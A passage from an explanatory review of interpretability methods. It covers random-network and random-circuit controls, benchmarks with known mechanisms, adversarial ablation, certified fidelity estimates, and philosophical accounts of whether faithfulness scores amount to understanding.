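*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar false discoveries in neural networks. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and still found activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations. It would not help when a method does much better than chance but no better than it does on a random network. For such cases they propose a test:

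1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Randomise the network's weights, keep its architecture, and apply the whole method again, including any fitting. Do this B times.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

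One study compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what training added.

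The choice of what to randomise affects what a control can show. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Using the embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variation. When the experimenters kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them, a probe on the last layer explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers beat this control by about 25 standard deviations, which is good evidence that the later layers add something. If the experimenters had compared those layers with guessing instead, they would also have counted information already in the embeddings as the later layers' contribution.

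This test would reject the most flexible alignment maps, which scored nearly 100% on untrained networks. But passing it shows only that the score depends on training. The test cannot distinguish between circuits that all reproduce the trained network's output. Drori used a different control, which kept the trained weights but changed the task to a nonsense one.

### Random circuits in the same network

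A researcher can also randomise the circuit and leave the network unchanged. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits this way. They built each random circuit by adding paths from input to output until it had a chosen number of edges. A published circuit passed if a significance test indicated that it was more faithful than at least 90% of such random circuits.

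The name-completion and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit that large can still easily miss an edge the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it will have all 20 only 12% of the time. Beating random circuits shows that a circuit is not an arbitrary selection, but the circuit may still contain parts that do nothing and omit parts that matter.

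Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the original model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge does more damage than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

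Two circuits from compiled programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the last two, the Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the name-completion and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they detect no problem, which can also happen when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They found that for name completion and Greater-Than, resampling the whole model did less damage than resampling the circuit alone, so the damage from removing a circuit is not a reliable measure of its quality.

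A control can show that a test is too easy. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by patching the Name Mover Heads in three networks. IIA was 99.5% in a circuit from a model with extra training to concentrate the task in fewer parts, 98.5% in a circuit from the model without that training, and 99.5% in the complete unmodified model. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence about any one of them. Patching the heads that feed the Name Movers separated the three better.

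### Networks trained to contain a known mechanism

To test whether a method recovers the true mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. The Tracr compiler turns short programs into transformer weights, but most of these weights are zero, unlike those of a typical trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to follow given programs.

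They started from an existing technique that patches the program and the network in the same way during training and penalises any difference in their outputs. It leaves parts of the network outside the intended circuit free to interfere. For example, suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network has three units:

- A = 3x + 2
- B = x
- C = x

The network outputs A + B − C. Its answers are always right, and patching A always has the effect the program predicts. But patching B alone from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 5 to 9. The stricter training method that Gupta and colleagues use also patches the parts outside the circuit and penalises the network if its answer changes. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of patch gave the required answer on every validation trial.

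They then compared five discovery methods by how well each ranked the true edges above the others. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, did significantly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, did not show which of the two was better. The gradient-based method EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to 100%, so the benchmark may put some gradient methods at an unusual disadvantage.

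Gupta and colleagues also tested the networks with kinds of ablation they had not used in training. Under mean ablation, only the parts inside the intended circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation other parts did too. They think this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, though zero ablation has a reputation for being unreliable. The strict training allows outside parts to contribute a constant, which mean ablation would preserve and zero ablation would remove.

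The benchmark's networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case check, meaning that a method that fails it is unlikely to give faithful results on large language models, but passing it does not show that a method will.

### Two scores for circuits of every size

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues combines a network of this kind with ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, it measures faithfulness, f, for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. It then plots f against the share of edges and computes two areas:

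CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under f

CMD (circuit–model distance) = area between f and 1

Finding the parts that help with a task should raise CPR, while finding every part that affects the task should bring CMD close to 0. If f fell from 1.2 at every size to 0.8 at every size, CPR would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, but CMD would stay at 0.2.

Mueller and colleagues can check the edges directly in the built network. They report the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one.

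| Method | AUROC, built network (higher is better) | CMD, name completion in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG on activations, with resampling | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge separately had the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked the true edges of the built network worse than a random ranking did. These results do not contradict each other, because the two columns come from different networks and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. Still, a good CMD on one network is weak evidence that a method can find the true edges in another. Another reason for caution is that Mueller and colleagues computed CMD with resampling, which favours methods that search with resampling. Changing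 EAP from resampling to mean ablation made its CMD almost ten times worse but slightly improved its ranking of the true edges.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Nobody knows the true circuit in a large language model, but an explanation can still be wrong about an intervention that a researcher has not yet run. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a criterion called *agreement*:

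|observed change in logit − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

The prediction has to come from the explanation alone, without running the altered network. Suppose an explanation attributes 1.5 of the logit for "goal" to the concept of sports. It predicts that removing the concept will lower the logit by 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.25, a fall of 1.3 would satisfy the criterion, and a fall of 0.4 would not.

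Madsen and colleagues add a second condition, *validity*, which requires that the model's training covered the altered state. For instance, hiding a word is valid if the model was trained on text with hidden words. The condition is meant to exclude the unnatural activations that ablation and patching often create.

Their own language model, Steerling-8B, satisfies agreement exactly for its labelled concepts. It computes each logit as a sum of contributions from the concepts plus a remainder, so the predicted change in a logit is correct by arithmetic. This doesn't explain how the earlier layers activate a concept such as "sports", and it doesn't show that the concept's label is accurate. Madsen and colleagues point out that the predicted change would still be right if a variable labelled "sports" also carried information about gender.

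The tolerance also needs to be compared with the size of the interventions' effects. If no intervention in the test moves the logit by more than 0.2, someone who always predicts no change will pass with a tolerance of 0.25.

Prediction is much harder in ordinary models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test using cross-layer transcoder features that look alike but have different effects. The task was to pick out the right feature from groups of three to five. With only the passages that activate each feature most strongly, the right feature's average normalised rank was 0.457 (lower is better). Adding the words each feature promotes improved the rank to 0.446, and adding instead the later features it affects improved it to 0.381. Knowing the connections seems to help, but there were only ten groups and the predictions were still far from reliable.

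A researcher who can adjust an intervention after seeing its effect may find a strength or layer that confirms almost anything. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) removes some of this freedom when testing whether a model's explanation of its own answer depends on its internal representation of a cue. It finds a direction for the cue using four-fifths of the items and tests it on the rest. The experimenter either removes the activation's component along that direction or replaces that component with its exact value from a run with a different cue. Neither change has an adjustable strength, and the rules forbid scaling either one up later.

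It also helps to hold back some of the interventions. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a predictor learns from 88 interventions on a network (24 removals of single units, 56 removals of pairs and 8 substitutions), then predicts the results of the held-back ones. The researchers ran a pilot with five random seeds, fixed four main hypotheses, and tested them on 20 new seeds.

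The held-out interventions should differ in kind from those used in the search, since explanations can fail when the interventions become more severe. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version merged a layer's 512 units into 256. It gave the same answer as the original network on 98.4% of trials when each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Geng and colleagues similarly held back a kind of intervention, scoring circuits with zero ablation but judging them by resampling.

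Fixing predictions in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the explanation to fit the results, but someone still has to think of a test that would refute the explanation. For example, a researcher could have used Drori's second-name circuits to predict the network's output on any number of opposite-gender sentences in advance, and nearly all the predictions would have been right.

### Ablations chosen at random or by an adversary

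Complete ablation, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, can miss components whose effects cancel. In the network that outputs A + B − C, setting both B and C to zero leaves the output at 3x + 2, so a circuit with only A gets a perfect score. Removing B alone lowers the output from 5 to 4 when x is 1, but complete ablation tests only the case where B and C are both removed.

The central idea of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is to test many combinations. The paper splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other. It builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which looks for pieces that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few mattering on any input.

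For each piece at each token, a trained function gives an importance g between 0 and 1. The piece is then multiplied by a mask m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on. The network's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of masks. There are too many combinations to test, so the earlier method chooses masks at random. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to maximize the KL divergence from the original output.

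The adversary can find errors that random masks are very unlikely to reveal. Suppose a network has 100 pairs like B and C, with x equal to 1, and the explanation treats them all as unimportant. With random masks, the errors in different pairs mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about 4. The adversary can keep every B and remove every C, which shifts the output by 100. To pass this test, the explanation has to include B and C among the important components, even though they cancel in normal runs.

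Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces, depending on the cutoff. These gaps represent much of the original model's training, since it had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.84 after 27%.

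The adversary did far more damage, and the amount depended on how long it searched:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model therefore had a higher divergence than this uniform model would.

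The decomposition may still be useful despite this result. The masks protect important pieces because an adversary that could switch them off would break any network, but that still leaves nearly 9,800 pieces for it to adjust at a typical token. Suppose half of these each raise a logit by a negligible 0.001 and the other half each lower it by the same amount. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only those that raise it lowers it by almost 5. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness may not be desirable. In this evaluation they also limited the adversary to one setting for each piece across a whole batch of text, so it could not tailor its attack to each token.

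The decomposition looks fairly robust after 20 attack steps and hopeless after 160, and there is no obvious place to stop. It was also trained to resist this kind of attack, so the test is not fully independent of the training. In a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers write that adversarial ablation seemed important for faithfulness when they built attribution graphs from the pieces. Even a decomposition that survived every permitted attack would show only which pieces the output depends on, and a researcher could still misinterpret what those pieces compute.

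### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's digit-recognition results of 98.4% and 55.9% are both estimates from a limited number of trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, or CIF, is a set of statistical procedures for reporting how uncertain such estimates are. The researcher first has to define what they are estimating:

true score = average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions

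The two results estimate different quantities, because each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped under one distribution and a 50% chance under the other. The estimate also depends on the choice of score. In another test with a swap probability of 50%, the estimated fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.578 when he used a version of the KL divergence, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error.

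Researchers often look at their results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is calculated as if they had chosen the number of trials beforehand. If they keep checking and stop when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true score more than 5% of the time. CIF uses *confidence sequences*, which give an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true score. Researchers can therefore stop at any point.

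The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points. After 2,000 trials, it gives a margin of ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for a test that fixed the number of trials at 2,000 in advance. In a second version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true score by guessing whether the next result will be higher or lower than that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. CIF rules out any value for which the stake has grown that much. This version narrows the margin much faster when results vary little.

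Asiaee compared the betting method with a simpler one on name completion in GPT-2 small, copying the activations of selected heads from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the logit difference. After 2,000 trials, the betting method had a margin of about ±0.005. It needed 357 trials to certify that the true average recovery was at least 95%, while the simpler method could not do so within 2,000.

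CIF also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, without changing the quantity they estimate. If they sample an intervention three times as often as the stated distribution would, they count each result a third as much. This did not always save time, since certifying one simplified digit network took 131 trials this way and 64 with ordinary sampling. Asiaee found the method more useful for finding failures than for certifying scores that were already high. Researchers who test many circuits and report the best also need a stricter standard. For 20 circuits, the simplest correction is to allow each a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%.

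A certificate applies only to the stated average, so an explanation can be certified even if it always fails on one type of input. The recovery score is also capped at 100%, so it would hide the far higher individual scores that Miller and colleagues found for the name-completion circuit.

A certificate also doesn't show that an explanation is right. A circuit with only three Name Mover Heads also recovered 96.4% and needed 110 trials to certify an average of at least 90%, compared with 102 for the 13-head circuit. The three heads do well because copying their activations from a normal run also brings in the results of earlier steps, including the detection of the repeated name. Asiaee says CIF solves the problem of estimation, not identification, which is whether the explanation captures the causal structure at all. CIF could just as easily certify the perfect score of a flexible alignment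 map on an untrained network.

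## Whether a high score is evidence of understanding

Researchers usually report a high score in support of a larger claim. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The explanation has a high score.
2. So it captures the network's causal structure.
3. So whoever holds it understands the network.

Researchers can establish the score quite firmly if they state the formula, the inputs and the interventions. To infer causal structure from the score, they also need to know how easily a false explanation could have scored just as high. Whether capturing the causal structure amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

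### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the difference between a score and a causal claim as "validation is not identification". A validation score records what happened when researchers intervened. Identification means showing that the data and stated assumptions together rule out all but one causal account.

Suppose that patching a component changes a network's answer. To conclude that the network normally produces its answer through that component and the others in the explanation, a researcher has to assume at least three things:

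- The patch did not work through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.
- The explanation includes every component that contributes to the behaviour.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

All three assumptions can fail even when the effect is large. An alignment map also requires the assumption that the search found a correspondence already in the network rather than creating one.

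Lin and Liu examined ten papers, several of them well known, to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section listing the assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three others added caveats. Only two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were studies of how such scores fail. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on patched directions.

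Two people then classified 30 papers and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 used a score as a substitute for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on patching, where researchers had already published warnings about illusions.

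This larger audit is weaker than it looks. The two people saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. The two people also agreed little about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and don't claim to measure how common the problem is.

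They also unfairly say that Wang and colleagues never considered the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues defined completeness partly to catch such duplicate pathways, and reported that their own circuit failed one version of the test. But the argument doesn't depend on the audit. A score can't support a causal claim without some assumption, stated or unstated, about what else could have produced that score.

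Lin and Liu want papers to state whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They borrow this norm from econometrics and concede that such sections could become boilerplate. Even so, a reader who sees "the patch activates no dormant pathway" listed as an assumption knows which control to ask for.

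### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of evidence can support which claims. It uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts causal questions into three levels. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
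|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

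Showing that activations predict a behavior does not show that they cause it. For example, an earlier layer might detect some other feature of the prompt, such as an aggressive tone, and influence both the activations and the model's refusal, so the activations could predict refusal perfectly without causing it.

An intervention's average effect doesn't show its counterfactual effect on each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and still refuses 50 after a researcher ablates a component. The ablation may have changed none of the model's decisions, or it may have reversed all 100. The average effect is zero in both cases.

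Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or a phrase such as "the circuit". They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The figure also depends on how strong a claim they took each verb to imply, since researchers may use "encodes" loosely.

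The gap between interventions and counterfactuals is narrower for neural networks than for most things people study. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Comparing the 100 prompts one by one would show whether the ablation had reversed anything. But Joshi and colleagues list as an open question under what conditions patching gives the counterfactual answer.

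A researcher cannot learn from rerunning the prompt how to translate a question about concepts into a change of activations. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has a definite answer only if the researcher knows which change amounts to recognising harm and alters nothing else. Identifying that change again requires finding the right alignment map.

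No level of the hierarchy guarantees a unique explanation either. Several explanations may fit the available evidence equally well, and Joshi and colleagues call such a set an *equivalence class*. They compare its members to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. How small the class needs to be depends on the purpose. They suggest that someone steering a model may need only the group of directions that carries a concept, while someone editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual directions.

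### How much a pass should change the odds

The strength of a test result depends on how much more often true explanations pass than false ones. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of true explanations that pass) / (share of false explanations that pass)

The fraction on the right is called the *likelihood ratio*. The table uses made-up numbers for two tests and an explanation that starts with a 20% chance of being true. For simplicity, it treats explanations as either true or false.

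| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| True explanations that pass | 95% | 90% |
| False explanations that pass | 80% | 10% |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 1.19 | 9 |
| Chance of being true after a pass | 23% | 69% |
| Chance of being true after a failure | 6% | 3% |

The lenient test rejects fewer true explanations, but passing it is almost no evidence that an explanation is true. Failing it cuts the odds that the explanation is true to a quarter of what they were. A score can therefore help eliminate explanations while giving little support to the ones that survive.

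Whether a high score is evidence of understanding depends partly on how likely the same search was to find a false explanation that also passes. Suppose a false explanation picked at random has a 1% chance of passing. If a search tries 200 of them independently and reports any that passes, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding at least one. A search can therefore find a false explanation that passes a test that looks very strict for a single hypothesis, which is why Drori could find a small circuit for a nonsense task.

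Controls give a rough idea of how often false explanations pass. On name completion, the most flexible alignment map that Sutter and colleagues tried scored about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. Its score therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that training produced the algorithm. With new names, only the trained network passed, so the same score was much stronger evidence.

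*What Would Falsify It?* tests whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on an internal record of a cue, here an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer. In the most promising case, a fitted direction recovered the cue very accurately, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on random directions with similar geometry. These results would normally count as success, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had little to do with which answer the cue named.

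The paper recommends reporting only the excess over this kind of control. It also stresses that a failed test means "not established", because the model might use the cue through a pathway the intervention missed.

Wu and colleagues hold that a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) justifies more confidence that the algorithm can stand in for the network. They add that a perfect score makes the algorithm a faithful explanation "under the set of interventions we perform". They report an IIA of around 85% for the language model Alpaca, even in demanding tests on new kinds of input.

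The claim that a higher score justifies more confidence in an explanation is right as long as the likelihood ratio (how much more likely a true explanation is than a false one to get that score) rises with the score. That is plausible for linear maps and varied tests, but it isn't guaranteed. With flexible maps, two small models that never learned name completion scored higher before training than after. A perfect score should make us more suspicious if false explanations found by a powerful search nearly always score 100%, while true ones score around 85% because real networks are messy.

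Several tests are better than one only if they would catch different mistakes. Passing two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, multiplies the odds by 81. But Drori's second-name circuits would pass a second batch of opposite-gender sentences for the same reason they passed the first, so the second batch would hardly change the odds.

Identification is the limiting case, in which no false explanation could pass the tests if the stated assumptions hold. In the two-input puzzle, repeating the original tests never rules out the false cause, but a single test in which the two inputs differ does.

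### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Drori, commenting on the work of Lange and colleagues, cares about unfaithfulness only to the extent that it makes a circuit predict the wrong behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find it. Lange thinks faithfulness requires more than predicting behaviour correctly on such inputs. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

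Interventions can distinguish between methods that give the same answer. If a network calculates 12 × 34 by adding up 34 twelves, producing the totals 12, 24, 36 and so on, then overwriting 24 with 25 would change the answer from 408 to 409. The school method instead adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, so someone who thought the network used it would have no reason to expect a total of 24. The two-step Boolean circuit that a cross-layer transcoder rebuilt in one step is a similar case.

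Drori's standard is enough for someone who will only run the network as it is and can check the inputs that matter, but not for someone who plans to edit the network or wants to know whether it calculated an answer or looked it up. If two explanations agreed about every input and every intervention on the variables they mention, they would not differ causally at that level of detail.

In practice, many of the same experiments are useful under both standards. Nobody can run a language model on every input, and one reason to learn the mechanism is to help predict which untested inputs will cause problems.

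Other researchers go further than Drori and judge interpretability by its usefulness on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues discuss one such proposal, in which Neel Nanda and others recommend choosing measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the smaller task is informative only if it rules out internal accounts that would succeed on that task but fail at the larger goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which did worse when the data changed. Their reply is fair, but it applies equally to explanations that aim to describe the mechanism, which also have to hold up on new data. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing under varied conditions is part of the answer.

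Olah treats mechanistic faithfulness as central and simplicity as a separate matter. If a replacement model has the wrong mechanism, the main reason for studying it is gone. Researchers can still learn true things from a model that has the right mechanism in an awkward form, though doing so takes more effort. He thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree, and he offers all these views as preliminary.

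Olah worries about transcoders in particular because they model computation. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, and a poor choice of features makes the network harder to understand but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. A transcoder also gives an account of how one set of features produces the next, and that account can be false.

### Explanation as answering what-if questions

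The idea that a good explanation predicts the effects of interventions has a long history in philosophy. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, hold that to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on, which allows people to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Suppose a plant's height is given by

height = a × water + b × fertiliser + other influences

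A rule relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser explains the height if it correctly predicts, at least within some range, how the height would change with more of either. The rule can do this even though it has exceptions and is not a law of nature.

An explanation is *deeper*, in their terms, if it stays correct under a wider range of changes to the thing it explains. A theory of how plants grow would still work after a flood that made the simple equation useless. An account of GPT-2 therefore becomes deeper by covering more interventions on GPT-2, not merely by applying to other networks as well.

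The range must also be free of gaps. Galileo's law relates the height h from which an object falls, in metres, to the time t it takes, in seconds:

h = 4.9t²

Hitchcock and Woodward describe how to construct a rival that is right only at chosen heights. For 10 and 20 metres, it would be

h + (h − 10)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

At both heights the extra term is zero and the two formulas agree. At 15 metres, the left-hand side of the rival formula is 15 − 25 = −10, so no landing time satisfies it. They compare a formula like this to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day. They say it explains nothing, even at 10 metres, because an explanation has to hold for all values near the actual one.

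Like the rival formula, an alignment map that works as a lookup table gives the right answers at the listed points for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. This suggests testing an explanation on small variations of the interventions it has already handled correctly. It is less clear what counts as a small variation in text, since changing one name in a sentence can matter more than rewriting the rest.

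Geiger and colleagues apply the same view of explanation to computation. Even a contrived alignment map meets that view's basic standard, and they think it would be hard to ask for more if the aim were to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. But researchers almost never have that aim. They see only a sample of what a network does, they want to know how it will behave after further training, and the tasks they care about have no complete list of cases. A good explanation also has to suit the goals and limitations of the people who use it.

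### A processor with every wire known

A neuroscience study shows that someone can have complete causal information about a system and still be far from understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Hobbyists had mapped all 3,510 of its switching transistors and their connections, and a simulation built from the map could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

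Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the rest stopped some games but not others, so a researcher might call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". That label would correctly predict the effect of disabling the transistor in these three games, but it would probably fail on a fourth, because the transistor belongs to some simple part, such as an adder, that Donkey Kong happens to need when it starts.

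Observing the chip was no more reliable. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but none of the transistors in Jonas and Kording's examples had a direct role in setting that brightness.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" says that a satisfying account of the chip describes it at several levels. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The paper also mentions other standards for understanding, such as being able to repair a broken chip or replace one of its parts with an artificial equivalent.

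A neural network's weights specify it completely, as a full wiring map specifies a chip. An "explanation" consisting of the whole network gets a perfect faithfulness score, and running it with any part changed gives the correct result of that change. But researchers who have the weights are still trying to understand the network, so a perfectly faithful account isn't enough for understanding.

However, the study is weaker evidence about whether present interpretability methods would succeed on a chip. Apart from removing single transistors, its methods mostly analysed recorded activity, and none tested a proposed algorithm by patching. Jonas and Kording say that the right hypothesis would be reasonably easy to test once someone had thought of it. Engineers also designed the chip in parts that people could understand, whereas training doesn't guarantee that a network will have such parts.

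### A faithful account too large to grasp, or a simple one that is slightly false

The what-if account of explanation makes it hard to justify preferring a simple explanation to the full list of weights. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that high-level explanations, such as those in psychology, easily count as causally relevant on this account. But early versions of the account don't seem able to show that they are ever better than detailed physical ones. If we simply counted the what-if questions each explanation lets us answer, GPT-2's weights would always beat "it crosses out the repeated name."

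Other theories give simplicity a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers the what-if account, accounts based on mechanisms, and the "kairetic" account. On the kairetic account, a good explanation leaves out every causal detail that makes no difference to the outcome. This would justify leaving most of a network's weights out of an explanation of a given behaviour, but only if those weights make no difference to it.

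A simpler reason to prefer the short account is that a person can use it to make predictions. Anyone with the weights can run GPT-2 on a new sentence and see what it does without understanding why. Someone who knows that it rules out the repeated name can predict the result before running it. Wang and colleagues did this when they guessed that repeating both names would cause the network to make mistakes.

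People can still understand a large account if they can organise it. Students learn how a processor with thousands of transistors works because they can think about an adder without thinking about its gates. Grouping a network's parts this way adds new claims, though, and each needs its own test. If nobody finds a good grouping, Olah's tax would be very high. A computer could still use the full account to answer particular questions, but that would help people control the network more than understand it.

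Part of the case for a simple but slightly false account comes from Geiger and colleagues, who imagine a network that does the hierarchical equality task by the obvious algorithm, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. A more complicated algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly and so score higher. But the simple algorithm may explain more. With it, we can say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents the two objects, whereas in the complicated algorithm the mistake is part of the method. The simple algorithm may also predict better, because if further training removed the mistake, it would become exactly right and the complicated one would be wrong.

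Hitchcock and Woodward similarly find that accuracy and depth can conflict. In their example, an older style of economics described particular institutions accurately but explained little, while a newer theory of firms and markets explains more but ignores many details.

But the details a simple account omits may matter most. "The model checks whether the list is nested" is a simple and nearly true description of Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. The fuller description, in which an attention head averages a signal over the preceding text, predicted that the model would fail on long lists. Knowing about that failure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model than knowing about the many cases where the two descriptions agree. People can safely use a slightly false account only if they know roughly where it is wrong.

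Neither a faithfulness score nor IIA measures whether an explanation helps anyone understand the network. To test this directly, researchers could give people the explanation, ask them to predict the effects of new inputs and interventions without running the network, and compare their predictions with those of people who had seen only the network's ordinary behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of this test with a language model as the reader, the descriptions from natural language autoencoders did not help, despite good reconstruction scores.
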